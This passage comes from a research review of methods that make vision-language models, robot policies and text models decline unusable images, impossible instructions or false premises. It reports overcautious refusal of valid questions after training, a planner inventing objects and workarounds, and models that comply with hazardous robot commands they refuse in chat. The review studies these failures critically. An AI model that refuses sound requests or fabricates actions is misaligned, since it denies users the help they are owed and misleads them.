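A much simpler method achieves nearly the same mirage rate. Ahmed and colleagues used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match, to reject questions with a low score, and let the stock model answer the rest. This combination produced mirages on 6.0% of unusable images and false abstention on 25.8% of right ones, compared with 6.0% and 29.2% for a TIDE-trained model. SigLIP scores the right image above one from another domain about 96% of the time, but above one from the same domain only 81% of the time. A system can therefore reach a low overall mirage rate by doing little more than checking that the question and the picture are about the same subject. The TIDE-trained model answered more questions correctly when given the right image, 45% compared with 38% for the SigLIP combination. On most of the other models, TIDE also had fewer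 mirages than SigLIP at the same rate of false abstention.

In one run, the mirage rate also rose with how alike the paired images looked, from 2% for the least similar third of same-domain pairs to 38% for the most similar third. Much of this gap comes from differences between domains, since chest radiographs all resemble each other. When pairs were compared only within their own domain, the rate rose only from 15% to 23%.

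Some evidence suggests that the model does respond to missing detail. A version trained only on the second stage declined 22% of questions when the correct image was sharp and 75% when it was heavily blurred. The stock model's refusal rate rose from 10% to 27% for the same change. Training had included no deliberately blurred images, so the model had not learned blur as a signal to decline. But it may have declined because the images looked unfamiliar, without identifying which details the question needed.

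### New domains and other tests

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether declining carries over to unfamiliar subjects. They removed one of the ten collections at a time from the second stage, retrained the model and tested it on the missing collection. The mirage rate averaged 9.0%, close to the 8.5% for the model trained on all ten and far below the stock model's 45.0%. But when pathology questions were missing from training, the model failed to answer 59% of them even with the right image, so some of the apparent transfer may be a tendency to decline whatever is unfamiliar.

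Results were better on MMStar, an outside collection of multiple-choice questions. Ahmed and colleagues used 1,028 of its questions and added black and wrong images. Without further training, TIDE reduced mirages from 38.0% to 5.2%. Accuracy with the right image went from 56.3% to 56.7%, and false abstention stayed below 3%. This is the strongest evidence that the method can work without making a model refuse too much, but it comes from a single training run, the one with the lowest false abstention.

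TIDE made no measurable difference on HallusionBench, which includes questions about optical illusions and edited figures. Accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after. This test is closer to an ordinary false premise because the picture is the right one and the model has to examine what it shows. The second stage of training may also have made the models say "yes" too often. By a simple count of replies, the stock model said "yes" to 30% of the questions with images, and the versions trained with the second stage did so for 55–67%, while "yes" was the correct answer to 43%. Learning to reject the wrong picture evidently did not make the models more sceptical of false claims about the right picture.

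TIDE was less affected by pressure to answer. When the prompt told the models to answer directly and without explanation, the stock model's mirage rate doubled from 45% to 90%, while the trained model's rose from 14% to 16%. Chen and colleagues found that similar instructions stop text models from correcting false premises. Training on unusable images seems to help a model object even when it is told not to explain, at least for the kinds of image in the training data.

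### How many valid questions the model declines

The four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the same examples and settings and differed only in their random seed. They reached very different balances between mirages and false abstention:

| Run | Mirages, all unusable images (%) | Mirages, same domain (%) | False abstention (%) | Accuracy with the right image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock model | 45.0 | 37.5 | 2.6 | 47.0 |
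| Seed 0 | 14.4 | 35.4 | 3.5 | 52.6 |
| Seed 1 | 5.5 | 15.5 | 23.8 | 46.4 |
| Seed 2 | 5.8 | 15.8 | 25.0 | 45.7 |
| Seed 3 | 12.1 | 30.9 | 7.1 | 51.7 |

The runs with the fewest mirages declined up to a quarter of the questions they should have answered. The run that wrongly declined the fewest, 3.5%, produced almost as many same-domain mirages as the stock model. This comparison is slightly unfair to TIDE, because the stock model often describes the wrong picture, which doesn't count as a mirage, while the trained model has learned to give short answers or refuse. Still, this version would give little extra protection to a user who uploads the wrong radiograph.

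Most of the variation reflects how readily each model declines, not how well it recognises a wrong image. Both declining sentences begin with the same token, so Ahmed and colleagues could trade false abstentions against mirages without retraining a model, by making that token more or less likely at the start of the reply. On the development questions, making it less likely reduced seed 2's false abstention rate from 29% to 10% and raised its mirage rate from 6% to 10%. When they adjusted seed 0 to the same false abstention rate, its mirage rate was 12%. The two runs had therefore learned to tell usable from unusable images nearly equally well, but chance had given them different thresholds for declining.

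Other models show the same problem, sometimes more severely. One run of InternVL3-8B had only 2.9% mirages but declined 44% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. The problem may be milder in larger models. After training, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had 10% mirages and 5% false abstention, but the rate for same-domain images fell only from 30% to 26%.

A developer should therefore report false abstention alongside the mirage rate, and preferably compare models at the same level of false abstention.

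### Changing refusal without changing the evidence

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, changed how often models refuse without changing the image or question. They used 900 questions from MoHoBench, a benchmark of questions that cannot be answered from the accompanying image. About a fifth have a false premise, and the rest are subjective, vague or dependent on missing context. A language model classified each reply as an answer or as a refusal for lack of evidence, for safety or for no clear reason.

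Without extra instructions, InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 14%, 27% and 35% of the questions, respectively. Telling them to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised these rates by 19 to 45 percentage points. Telling them to refuse unsafe requests had much less effect, with changes ranging from a 2-point fall to a 13-point rise. The effect therefore depended on what the instruction meant, not just on the added text.

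Moving the instruction about evidence from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points in both InternVL models and raised them by 15 in Qwen. Across all the instructions, moving one changed whether the model answered or refused on 14–24% of the questions. The image and the question stayed the same, so a difference in the evidence can't explain these switches.

Fine-tuning had an even larger effect. Suresh and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given replies, with three methods that train it to prefer better replies over worse ones. Supervised fine-tuning raised refusals to 88–95% without any extra instruction. But in some versions, up to a third of the replies combined a refusal with an attempt to answer, and users may well remember the guess instead of the refusal.

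These high rates don't establish that the models recognised what was missing. All 900 questions call for refusal, so a model could get a perfect score by recognising the style of the questions. Suresh and colleagues checked for indiscriminate refusal. None of the fine-tuned models refused a request to explain what was in the image, and their accuracy on MMMU, a collection of exam questions with images, did not change detectably. However, both controls differ from MoHoBench in wording or format, so a model that had learned only the style of unanswerable questions would also pass them.

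The third intervention changed the models' internal activations. Suresh and colleagues averaged a model's internal state over questions it naturally refused and over questions it naturally answered, and subtracted one average from the other:

*v* = mean state when refusing − mean state when answering.

They then added a fixed amount of *v* to the model's state while it processed the input and wrote its reply. This increased refusals in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, by 1 to 15 points. They tested random directions of the same size in two conditions and found no such effect. The models still described images when asked, and their exam accuracy again did not detectably change.

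Adding *v* and adjusting a TIDE-trained model's first token both change how likely a model is to refuse, without giving it new information about the picture. Many of the new refusals cited insufficient evidence, so the direction isn't purely a tendency to refuse, but a model can give that reason without having compared the picture with the question. Pairing each MoHoBench question with an image that answers it, where one exists, would show whether any of the three interventions improves that comparison.

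## What robot models learn from impossible instructions

A VLA that can decline an instruction only by holding still has to output almost no movement at every step, but its training recordings contain hardly any examples of this. Jang and colleagues point out that some developers even delete the moments when the arm is stationary from the recordings. Researchers have tried to make robots stop by adding a warning to the instruction, checking the instruction before the arm moves, and training on examples of holding still.

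### Starting without an instruction

Jang and colleagues tested six trained VLAs from five model families in the simulated kitchen of LIBERO's Goal suite, where ten tasks share one layout. They used the same 200 starting states in every test condition and changed only the instruction. They counted a robot as not having started only if it completed no task, touched nothing and moved its arm less than 5 cm.

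With an empty instruction, all six robots started moving in all 200 trials. Five completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of trials. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed a task in only 2.5% of trials, but it touched the stove first in 198 of the 200. No robot held still when the instruction was "do something" or "xxx" either.

This helps explain the results of Fang and colleagues, who found that π0.5 succeeded in only about 10% of Goal trials without an instruction. Jang and colleagues measured a similar 9.0% when they counted a trial as a success only if the robot completed the task its starting state belonged to. But π0.5 completed some task in 94% of the 200 trials, and it put the bowl on the plate in 119 of them. In most of the trials counted as failures, the robot had completed a different task.

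The instruction affects which task the robot performs. Jang and colleagues tested this on two versions of GR00T N1.7, one released by NVIDIA and one they had fine-tuned themselves. When given the instruction for a different task in the same scene, the robot completed the new task in 96.0% of trials with NVIDIA's version and 92.0% with their own. Jiang and colleagues saw GR00T ignore a changed target in the Object suite, but the scene usually reveals the task in that suite, unlike in the Goal suite.

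Jang and colleagues then gave the same two robots six instructions that name objects in the scene but ask for impossible actions, such as "eat the cream cheese". Neither robot held still in any of the 400 trials. NVIDIA's version completed one of the ten familiar tasks in 73.0% of trials, and the other version in 61.0%. Only one version was also given instructions about absent objects, such as "open the refrigerator door". It completed a task in 63.5% of those trials, almost the same as with an empty instruction (63.0%). The instruction seems to determine which familiar task the robot performs, and when it matches none of them, the robot usually performs one anyway.

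### A warning and a gate

The simplest remedy is to put a warning before the instruction. Jang and colleagues used "if no task is given do not move", but no robot held still in any trial with an empty, vague or nonsense instruction, and three robots completed more unrequested tasks with the warning than without it. They tried only one wording, but Hou and colleagues also found that asking VLAs to check premises helped little. Robots trained on short commands apparently treat the warning as part of the task description.

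Their second remedy is a gate, a program that decides before the first movement whether the robot may act. It makes the robot plan its opening movements twice from the same camera image, once with the given instruction and once with an empty one, and measures the distance *d* between the two plans. If *d* is no greater than a threshold τ, the gate holds the arm still for the whole trial.

The robot's plans also vary randomly, so τ has to allow for this. For each robot, Jang and colleagues generated ten plans for the same instruction in each of 50 starting states. They compared every pair of plans within a state and set τ at the 95th percentile of the 2,250 distances. An instruction passes only if it changes the plan by more than random variation usually does.

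| Robot model | Some task completed, empty instruction (%) | Success on ordinary instructions (%) | The same with the warning (%) | The same with the gate (%) | Held still by the gate, non-task inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues) | 63.0 | 92.5 | 88.0 | 91.5 | 98.5–100 |
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | 43.5 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 97.0 | 99.0–100 |
| π0.5 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 73.5 | 66.0–100 |
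| SmolVLA | 2.5 | 75.5 | 1.0 | 67.5 | 100 |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5 | 95.5 | 82.0 | 95.5 | 96.0–100 |
| Evo-1 | 56.5 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 87.5 | 100 |

The gate worked for every model except π0.5, which it wrongly kept from moving on 22% of ordinary instructions. Most of these errors came from three tasks, including the one π0.5 usually does without an instruction. Asking for that task hardly changes the model's plan, so the gate treats the instruction as empty.

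This error shows that the gate measures whether an instruction changes the robot's plan, not whether the robot can carry it out. Jang and colleagues did not run the gate on impossible instructions. It would probably let many through, because a sentence such as "open the refrigerator door" can change the plan by steering the robot towards a familiar task.

The gate's decision also has to come at the start. In the fine-tuned GR00T, only 11.1% of pairs of plans for different instructions were within τ of each other at the first camera image. By step 75, when the robot had usually touched something, 94.6% were. By then the image shows which task is under way, and the instruction makes little difference to the next movement.

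### Training a robot to hold still

For the third remedy, Jang and colleagues started from a GR00T N1.7 model that NVIDIA had trained on LIBERO's Long suite. They fine-tuned it for 5,000 steps on 200 recordings from the Goal suite, 20 per task. During training, each example had a 15% chance of having its instruction replaced by an empty string, one of eight neutral sentences or a random string of letters. The three kinds of replacement were equally likely. For these examples, the target was to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it was. They trained three models this way, each with a different random seed. The comparison model was the fine-tuned GR00T in the table above, which had the same training without the replacements.

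The training stopped the robots from doing unrequested tasks. In 1,800 trials where the instruction was either blank, "do something" or "xxx", none of the three robots completed a task, and they touched nothing in at least 98% of trials. The comparison model completed a task in 60.5% to 63.0% of its trials. The training did not noticeably reduce ordinary performance. The three robots had success rates of 95.0%, 91.5% and 94.0%, compared with 92.5% for the comparison model.

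Holding the arm in place was harder. Depending on the input, the first robot stayed within 5 cm in 87.5% to 100% of trials, the second in 1.0% to 57.0% and the third in 25.0% to 81.0%. Tiny movements added up over the 300 steps of a trial. The 5 cm limit exaggerates the differences between the robots, because the typical drift was about 3 cm for the first, 5 to 8 cm for the second and 4 to 5 cm for the third. Still, a developer who trained only one robot could not have known which result to expect.

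The training had no visible effect on how the robots responded to instructions about absent objects. They still always started, and they completed a task in about two thirds of trials. Each of the six instructions led to much the same outcomes in all three robots as in the comparison model. One asked the robot to put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket, though neither item was in this kitchen. That task came from the Long suite, on which NVIDIA had trained the original model. Jang and colleagues did not test the three robots on impossible actions.

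The training data explain this result. Every sentence that looked like a command came with a recording of the robot carrying it out, and none of the inputs that required the robot to stay still resembled a command. The form of the input therefore predicted the right response perfectly, much as black images did for some of the VLMs that Ahmed and colleagues trained.

A simple text filter would have done better on absent objects. Jang and colleagues describe one that accepts an instruction only if it contains a manipulation verb and uses only words from the scene. As described, it would reject "open the refrigerator door", since the kitchen has no refrigerator. But the filter doesn't check what is in the kitchen either, so "bowl" would stay on its list even if someone took the bowl away.

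### Training on instructions from other scenes

Yang and colleagues trained Leap-VLA on ordinary-looking instructions that mention a missing object, with zero movement as the target. Jang and colleagues left out examples of this kind.

Training on these examples alone only partly worked. Yang and colleagues found that on mismatched instructions, the robot still moved visibly in about 41% of video frames, whether or not the pair of instruction and scene had been in its training data. Adding feasible instructions in the same scenes raised this to 66% for familiar pairs and 70% for new ones, perhaps because holding still then made up a smaller share of the training. They suggest that zero movement is hard to learn because many slightly different movements can complete a task, while only one output is exactly zero. The drifting arms in Jang and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation.

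The robot reliably held still on mismatched instructions only after Yang and colleagues also trained the model to write a short description of the scene and a verdict on whether the instruction fits it. Visible movement on those instructions then fell to 0% of frames, and the robot still completed all 20 feasible trials. It completed fewer feasible trials as the weight of the written part in the total loss increased, from 20 at a weight of 0.05 to 19 at 0.1, 16 at 0.2 and 6 at 1.0. It held still equally well on mismatched instructions at every weight, so testing only those instructions would not have revealed the decline.

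Yang and colleagues also used the written verdict as a gate that could block the arm. It blocked 85 of 90 trials with familiar mismatched pairs and 81 of 90 with new ones. In the 14 trials it missed, the robot held still anyway. The gate let all 20 feasible trials through, but with so few trials, a gate that wrongly blocked 14% of feasible instructions would do the same about one time in twenty.

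The test can't rule out that the gate relies on wording. All the feasible trials used the Goal suite's own ten instructions, and all the mismatched ones used instructions from elsewhere. A text filter that accepted only those ten instructions would be right in all 200 trials, whereas the gate was right in 186. The test never paired the instructions from elsewhere with scenes where the robot could carry them out.

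The written explanations are better evidence. Whenever the gate blocked a trial, its explanation correctly named the missing objects. But the Goal scenes always contain the same bowl, plate, wine bottle, cream cheese, cabinet, stove and wine rack, so a model that had memorised this list could name the missing objects without using the image. The 14 misses are also a hint that the image has some influence. All of them involved an object that was partially present, and in these cases the verdict changed from one trial to the next, though chance variation in the generated text could also cause such changes.

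### RationalVLA: rejecting an instruction and carrying on

Song and colleagues built the decision to reject an instruction into RationalVLA's architecture. A VLM takes the instruction and camera image as input and ends its reply with one of two special markers. The marker for acting carries a numerical description of the task to a separate model that produces the movements. The marker for rejecting becomes a row of zeros, which stops the arm. About 30% of the training mixture came from the RAMA dataset of defective instructions, and the rest were ordinary recordings.

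The RAMA test begins each trial with a defective instruction and continues with five feasible tasks in wording the model has not seen. The score is the average number of those five tasks that the robot completes in a row. The robot gets no credit for rejecting the defective instruction, which affects the score only if the robot's response to it disrupts the later tasks. In one trial, a competing model called RoboFlamingo received an instruction about an orange block that did not exist. It put the red block in a cabinet instead, and then failed the next task, which was to lift the red block from the table.

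RationalVLA completed 2.26 tasks on average. The best alternative, in which GPT-4o screened the instructions for an action model called 3D Diffuser Actor, completed 1.30. However, most of this lead comes from understanding new wording, as a comparison with trials that had no defective instruction shows:

| System | Tasks completed, new wording only | Tasks completed, defective instruction first |
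|---|---|---|
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| RoboFlamingo | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o with 3D Diffuser Actor | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| RationalVLA | 2.48 | 2.26 |

RationalVLA led the GPT-4o combination by 1.06 tasks without a defective instruction and by 0.96 with one. Both systems kept a little over 90% of their score when one was included, so the test doesn't show that RationalVLA handled defective instructions better than GPT-4o, which had no training on RAMA. The comparison is imperfect because Song and colleagues give the GPT-4o combination the same scores as the action model alone when all instructions are feasible, which would be correct only if GPT-4o never rejected a feasible instruction.

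On instructions with familiar wording, RationalVLA completed 3.53 tasks and the action model alone 3.35, so learning to reject did not harm ordinary performance.

Results also varied by kind of defect. RationalVLA did particularly well after irrelevant or nonsensical requests and worst after requests for movements the arm cannot make. Song and colleagues attribute the first result to the VLM's command of language and describe the impossible movements as deceptive. The pattern fits a model that relies heavily on wording, since nonsense can be rejected without the camera, while an impossible movement often sounds like an ordinary command. The pattern is not conclusive, however, because the kinds of defect also differ in how much trouble they cause if the robot tries to comply.

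The tests on a real arm come closer to comparing the same request in a scene where it is possible and one where it isn't. "Lift the watermelon" was one of the basic tasks, and RationalVLA succeeded in 90% of 20 trials when the instruction was reworded, for example as a request to elevate the "Citrullus lanatus specimen". In another test, the robot was told "Lift the watermelon" when there was no watermelon, and then had to put a pepper in a bowl. It succeeded in 80% of those trials. If success required rejecting the watermelon request, the robot must have used more than the words, since the same request was possible in the other scene. However, the number of trials is small, and a robot that searched for the watermelon without finding it might still have gone on to move the pepper.

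### Searching before giving up

A robot at a desk can see everything relevant in one image, but an agent in *VLN-NF* has to search a room before it can report that an object, such as a stool, is missing.

*VLN-NF* tests the obvious approach of adding a NOT-FOUND action to an existing navigation agent and training it to imitate example searches. The agent, DUET, was trained on recorded routes, and it tends to give up too early. Many routes through a room are reasonable, and the examples don't show when a search is complete. The agent can learn that NOT-FOUND comes after some wandering without learning how much of the room it has to see first. Small errors also take it to places the example routes never covered, where it has no guidance.

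Counting only correct decisions would reward an agent for guessing at the door. *VLN-NF* therefore introduces a score called REV-SPL (Reach–Explore–Verify SPL), which extends SPL, a standard measure that rewards navigation agents for taking short routes. It simplifies to

REV-SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ *R*ᵢ · *D*ᵢ · *C*ᵢ · min(*p*ᵢ/ℓᵢ, ℓᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

For each of the N instructions, *R* is 1 if the agent reaches the right room and *D* is 1 if it makes the right decision. Each is 0 otherwise. *C* is the share of the room's objects that came into view, *p* is the length of the agent's search, and ℓ is the length of a reference search.

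Suppose the reference search is 10 metres long. An agent that walks 5 metres, sees 60% of the objects and correctly reports that there is no stool scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. One that walks 20 metres and sees everything scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.50. An agent that gives the same correct answer without searching scores 0.

The table shows results for buildings that were not in the training data. NavGPT, MapGPT and the Gemini agent use language models or VLMs without navigation training. *VLN-NF* proposes the ROAM method.

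| Agent | Reached the room (%) | Reached it and decided correctly (%) | Objects seen (%) | Search length | REV-SPL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8 | 33.8 | 69.5 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| NavGPT | 8.2 | 5.4 | 59.1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| MapGPT | 30.0 | 14.0 | 63.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4 | 22.0 | 80.9 | 14.2 | 1.5 |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6 | 37.6 | 82.1 | 9.9 | 6.1 |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6 | 41.4 | 82.8 | 22.0 | 5.6 |

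ROAM works in two stages. A version of DUET first navigates to the room. A language model then chooses where to look, using descriptions of each view, a list of detected objects and an estimate of the open floor in each direction. Meanwhile, an object detector searches every view for the object in the instruction. If the detector's confidence is high enough, the agent reports that it has found the object. Otherwise the agent keeps searching until it has enough evidence to stop, runs out of places to look or reaches a limit.

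Both stages improved REV-SPL. It was 0.8% when a language model did everything, rose to 5.6% with the trained navigator, and reached 6.1% when the estimate of open floor was also added.

ROAM's score is 45% higher than DUET's, mostly because it reaches the room more often and searches more of it. When they reached the room, DUET decided correctly in 63% of cases and ROAM in 64% with GPT-3.5 or 66% with GPT-4o. The target is present for half of the instructions, so an agent that always gave the same answer would be right about 50% of the time. Neither agent is much better than that at telling whether the object is there.

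The low REV-SPL scores partly reflect search length, so they don't mean that the agents were wrong 94% of the time. ROAM with GPT-3.5 reached the room and decided correctly in 37.6% of cases and saw about 82% of the objects, which would give it a score of around 31% without the term for search length. Most of the remaining loss comes from searches much shorter or longer than the reference, which is only one of many reasonable routes. ROAM scores lower with GPT-4o for the same reason, although it makes more correct decisions.

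Absence is hard to establish because an agent can compare the instruction with what it sees and still be looking in the wrong place. When ROAM with GPT-3.5 was given sound instructions but wrongly reported that an object was missing, the cause in 55.7% of cases was that it had not reached the right room. Problems recognising the object caused another 31.0% of these errors, and poor control of the search caused 13.3%.

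ROAM's detector searches for whatever object the instruction names, so the detector cannot reject a stool just because stools are unusual in laundry rooms. Comparing the instruction with the scene is built into ROAM, whereas DUET has to learn it from examples.

### Telling a planner when to abstain

Yeke and colleagues tested six VLMs as robot planners on the whole of RoboAbstention. The table shows how often each model abstained, overall and in four of the eight categories:

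| Model | Object is absent (%) | Already in the requested state (%) | Contradiction (%) | Several objects fit (%) | All eight categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2 | 28.5 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 39.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4 | 7.2 | 26.5 | 2.4 | 26.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7 | 15.5 | 28.6 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 31.7 | 7.0 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
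| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 9.2 |

Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google developed for robots, abstained less often than Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. More reasoning did not help either. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of the instructions with no extra reasoning and on 9.8% at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that models may use the extra reasoning to invent workarounds. For example, GPT-5.4 proposed squeezing an object to find out whether it was soft, although the robot had no sense of touch. In another failure, it made up a red card and described handing it over.

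The prompt probably contributed to these low rates, since it told the models to respond with what they would do to complete the task and never mentioned that they could decline. Yeke and colleagues then used a subset of 1,000 instructions to test prompts that did mention it. One listed the circumstances in which the robot should abstain. Another gave an example of each category, such as a red mug that is not on the table, and one of a feasible task. A third combined the list with the examples.

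The combined prompt raised abstention by Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from 18.2% to 93.6% on the same 1,000 instructions. The often quoted starting point of 16.5% comes from the full benchmark. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate rose from 15.4% to 88.6%. These few paragraphs had a far larger effect on the planners than the one-sentence warning had on VLAs. The planners still handle general language, so they can apply a condition in the prompt, whereas a VLA has learned to turn short commands into movements.

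This result does not show that the planners became better at checking premises, because Yeke and colleagues did not test the prompts on any feasible instructions. The prompt includes one feasible example, which shows the planner that it should sometimes act, but without such tests we don't know how often it would act on feasible instructions. The list in the prompt also closely matches the benchmark's categories.

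Whether the prompt is useful could easily depend on the missing figure. Suppose 5 of every 100 requests to a household robot are faulty. A robot that declines 93.6% of the faulty requests and 10% of the sound ones would correctly decline about 5 requests and wrongly decline about 10.

### Hazardous requests

Some researchers group dangerous requests with impossible ones, as Song and colleagues do in RAMA. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested dangerous requests separately. They gave seven recent language models five tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of these requests when asked for written instructions, but only 18–25% when controlling a simulated robot arm. Six of the models also directed the gripper's position on a real robot, and refused in 18% of 612 trials.

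This drop is only partly due to the models failing to recognise objects in the camera images. Sun and colleagues gave the models the same list of objects in a written test and in simulated control. The models refused the burner request in 51 of 70 samples when asked to write a plan as the robot, but never when they controlled the arm. A model's objections in chat are therefore weak evidence of what it will do when it controls a robot.

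A feasible instruction can still be hazardous. If a robot is asked to put a can on a burner, and both are there and within its ability to handle, a robot that checked every premise perfectly would find nothing wrong with the request. To recognize the hazard, it would also have to predict that the can might explode.

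## Side effects: true premises rejected and false claims absorbed

Many tests contain only questions with false premises. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*) also tested text models on questions with true premises. They found that nearly every method that made models better at correcting false premises also made them worse at answering questions with true ones.

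### What the methods gain and lose

Wang and colleagues used four benchmarks that contain both true-premise and false-premise questions. Three are CREPE, (QA)² and Syn-QA², the set of Wikidata pairs with swapped names. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the fourth, *Cancer-Myth*, from 994 common myths about cancer. Language models turned the myths into patients' questions, and physicians approved 585 of the 888 they reviewed. The version Wang and colleagues used also has 150 questions with true premises.

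The baseline was to ask each question directly, without mentioning false premises. The alternatives were:

- a critique prompt, which tells the model to look for errors in the question before answering
- a yes-or-no check, in which the model first decides whether the question contains a false assumption and then replies accordingly
- prompt optimisation, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt and a program keeps the best versions
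- decomposition, in which the model lists the question's presuppositions and fact-checks them before answering
- disabling attention heads, the method of Yuan and colleagues
- fine-tuning on false-premise questions mixed with ordinary ones, as Hu and colleagues did

Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five main models in the study, also scored the replies from 1 to 5. For a false premise, 1 means the reply ignored or reinforced the false claim, and 5 means the reply fully corrected it. For a true premise, 1 means the reply called the premise false, and 5 means the reply simply answered. Three graduate students checked the scoring on the other three benchmarks but not on Cancer-Myth, which requires medical expertise.

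The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B on Cancer-Myth without any reference passages, calculated from the share of replies that received each score.

| Method | False premises | True premises |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling attention heads | 1.04 | 5.00 |
| Direct answering | 1.09 | 5.00 |
| Critique prompt | 1.30 | 4.75 |
| Decomposition, with the model writing its own advice on how to answer | 1.78 | 4.85 |
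| Decomposition, after turning the question into a statement | 2.10 | 4.24 |
| Decomposition, basic version | 2.35 | 3.49 |
| Yes-or-no check | 4.19 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning | 4.34 | 1.00 |

Fine-tuning scored best on false premises, but the fine-tuned model also rejected all 100 true-premise questions in the test. This happened because every cancer question in the training data had a false premise, so the model could learn to object whenever a question was about cancer. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its true-premise questions, so Wang and colleagues took all the true-premise training questions from ARC-DA, the general question-answering set that Hu and colleagues had used.

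Fine-tuning did not help on CREPE, where the true-premise and false-premise training questions come from the same forum, so the subject was a much weaker cue. The share of false-premise questions with the worst score rose from 65% with direct answering to 68% after fine-tuning, and the share of true-premise questions with a perfect score fell from 97% to 92%. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only this one model, and a larger one might learn more from the same data. But the contrast with CREPE suggests that the high score on cancer myths came from recognising the subject.

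Disabling attention heads made almost no difference on Cancer-Myth. This is weak evidence against the method, because Wang and colleagues reused the heads that Yuan and colleagues had reported for questions about films, and heads that matter in one model may do something else in another.

### Fact-checkers that reject true claims

To find the cause of the trade-off, Wang and colleagues tested fact-checking separately. They gave each model presuppositions that people had already extracted or reconstructed, and asked only whether each was true or false. These are the results without passages or extra reasoning:

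| Model and benchmark | False presuppositions judged false (%) | True presuppositions judged true (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Cancer-Myth | 96.0 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Cancer-Myth | 93.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Syn-QA² | 92.3 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Syn-QA² | 92.3 | 74.0 |

On Cancer-Myth, Qwen2.5-7B called 96% of the false claims false, but also 84.5% of the true ones. The 96% is therefore weak evidence that it can tell true claims from false ones. Gemini was much better at telling them apart on Syn-QA², where the claims are about well-documented people and things.

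Decomposition can make this problem worse, because wrongly rejecting one true presupposition is enough to trigger an objection. If a model accepts 74% of true presuppositions and its errors are independent, it will accept all of them in a question with three true presuppositions only about 41% of the time (0.74³).

More evidence helped only in some cases. Giving Qwen four retrieved passages raised its accuracy on true claims in Syn-QA² from 26.0% to 32.0%, but giving it every available passage lowered its accuracy to 9.3%. With web search, Gemini correctly judged 76.3% of the true claims in Syn-QA² but only 31.0% of those in Cancer-Myth.

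Extra reasoning lowered Gemini's accuracy on true claims in Cancer-Myth from 32.8% to 21.6%. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* found that reasoning models were 2–11% more accurate than other models but still failed to challenge 26–42% of false presuppositions.

The low figures for true claims in Cancer-Myth may be partly due to unreliable labels. One of the researchers extracted the presuppositions from the sound questions without checking whether each was medically correct. In one question, an oncologist has advised a pregnant woman with breast cancer to end the pregnancy. The extracted presupposition is that doctors recommend this as part of breast cancer treatment. That is doubtful as a general claim, so a model that calls it false may be right. But Qwen also rejected most of the true claims in Syn-QA², which does not depend on such judgements.

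### How often real questions have false premises

Whether a method helps users overall depends on how often their questions have false premises. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and found false premises in about 13%. They compare this with 21% in a 2021 study by Kim and colleagues, 25% in CREPE and up to 100% in synthetic benchmarks. The 21% probably refers only to questions that had no answer in the source, which would make it a poor estimate for questions in general.

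The 13% estimate is uncertain. It comes from 100 questions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 21%. A second annotator disagreed with the first on 15% of the questions, which is more than the 13% estimated to have a false premise.

Wang and colleagues used the 13% to combine the two average scores, *F* for false premises and *T* for true ones:

weighted score = 0.13·*F* + 0.87·*T*.

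In an invented example, a model that rarely objects scores *F* = 2 and *T* = 5, so its weighted score is 0.26 + 4.35 = 4.61. Another model objects often and scores *F* = 4.5 and *T* = 3.5, which gives 0.585 + 3.045 = 3.63. The second model scores 2.5 points higher on false premises and only 1.5 points lower on true ones, but its weighted score is almost a point lower.

In general, a gain on false premises pays off only if

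0.13 × gain > 0.87 × loss,

so the gain must be at least 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, times the loss. Scores run from 1 to 5, so *F* can rise by at most 4 points. Even that would justify a loss of only 0.6 points on true premises. If 21% of questions had false premises, the gain would have to be only 3.8 times the loss, and if 8% did, it would have to be 11.5 times.

By this measure, Wang and colleagues conclude that direct answering is the best method and the yes-or-no check the worst. In the Cancer-Myth table above, direct answering scores 4.49 and the fine-tuned model 1.43. But when they optimised Gemini's prompt on both kinds of question, the optimised prompt tied with direct answering on Cancer-Myth at 4.65, averaged over the different amounts of evidence.

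### When one error costs more than the other

The weighted score counts a point lost on a false premise the same as a point lost on a true one. This is reasonable for a question about a film, but not when one error does much more harm than the other.

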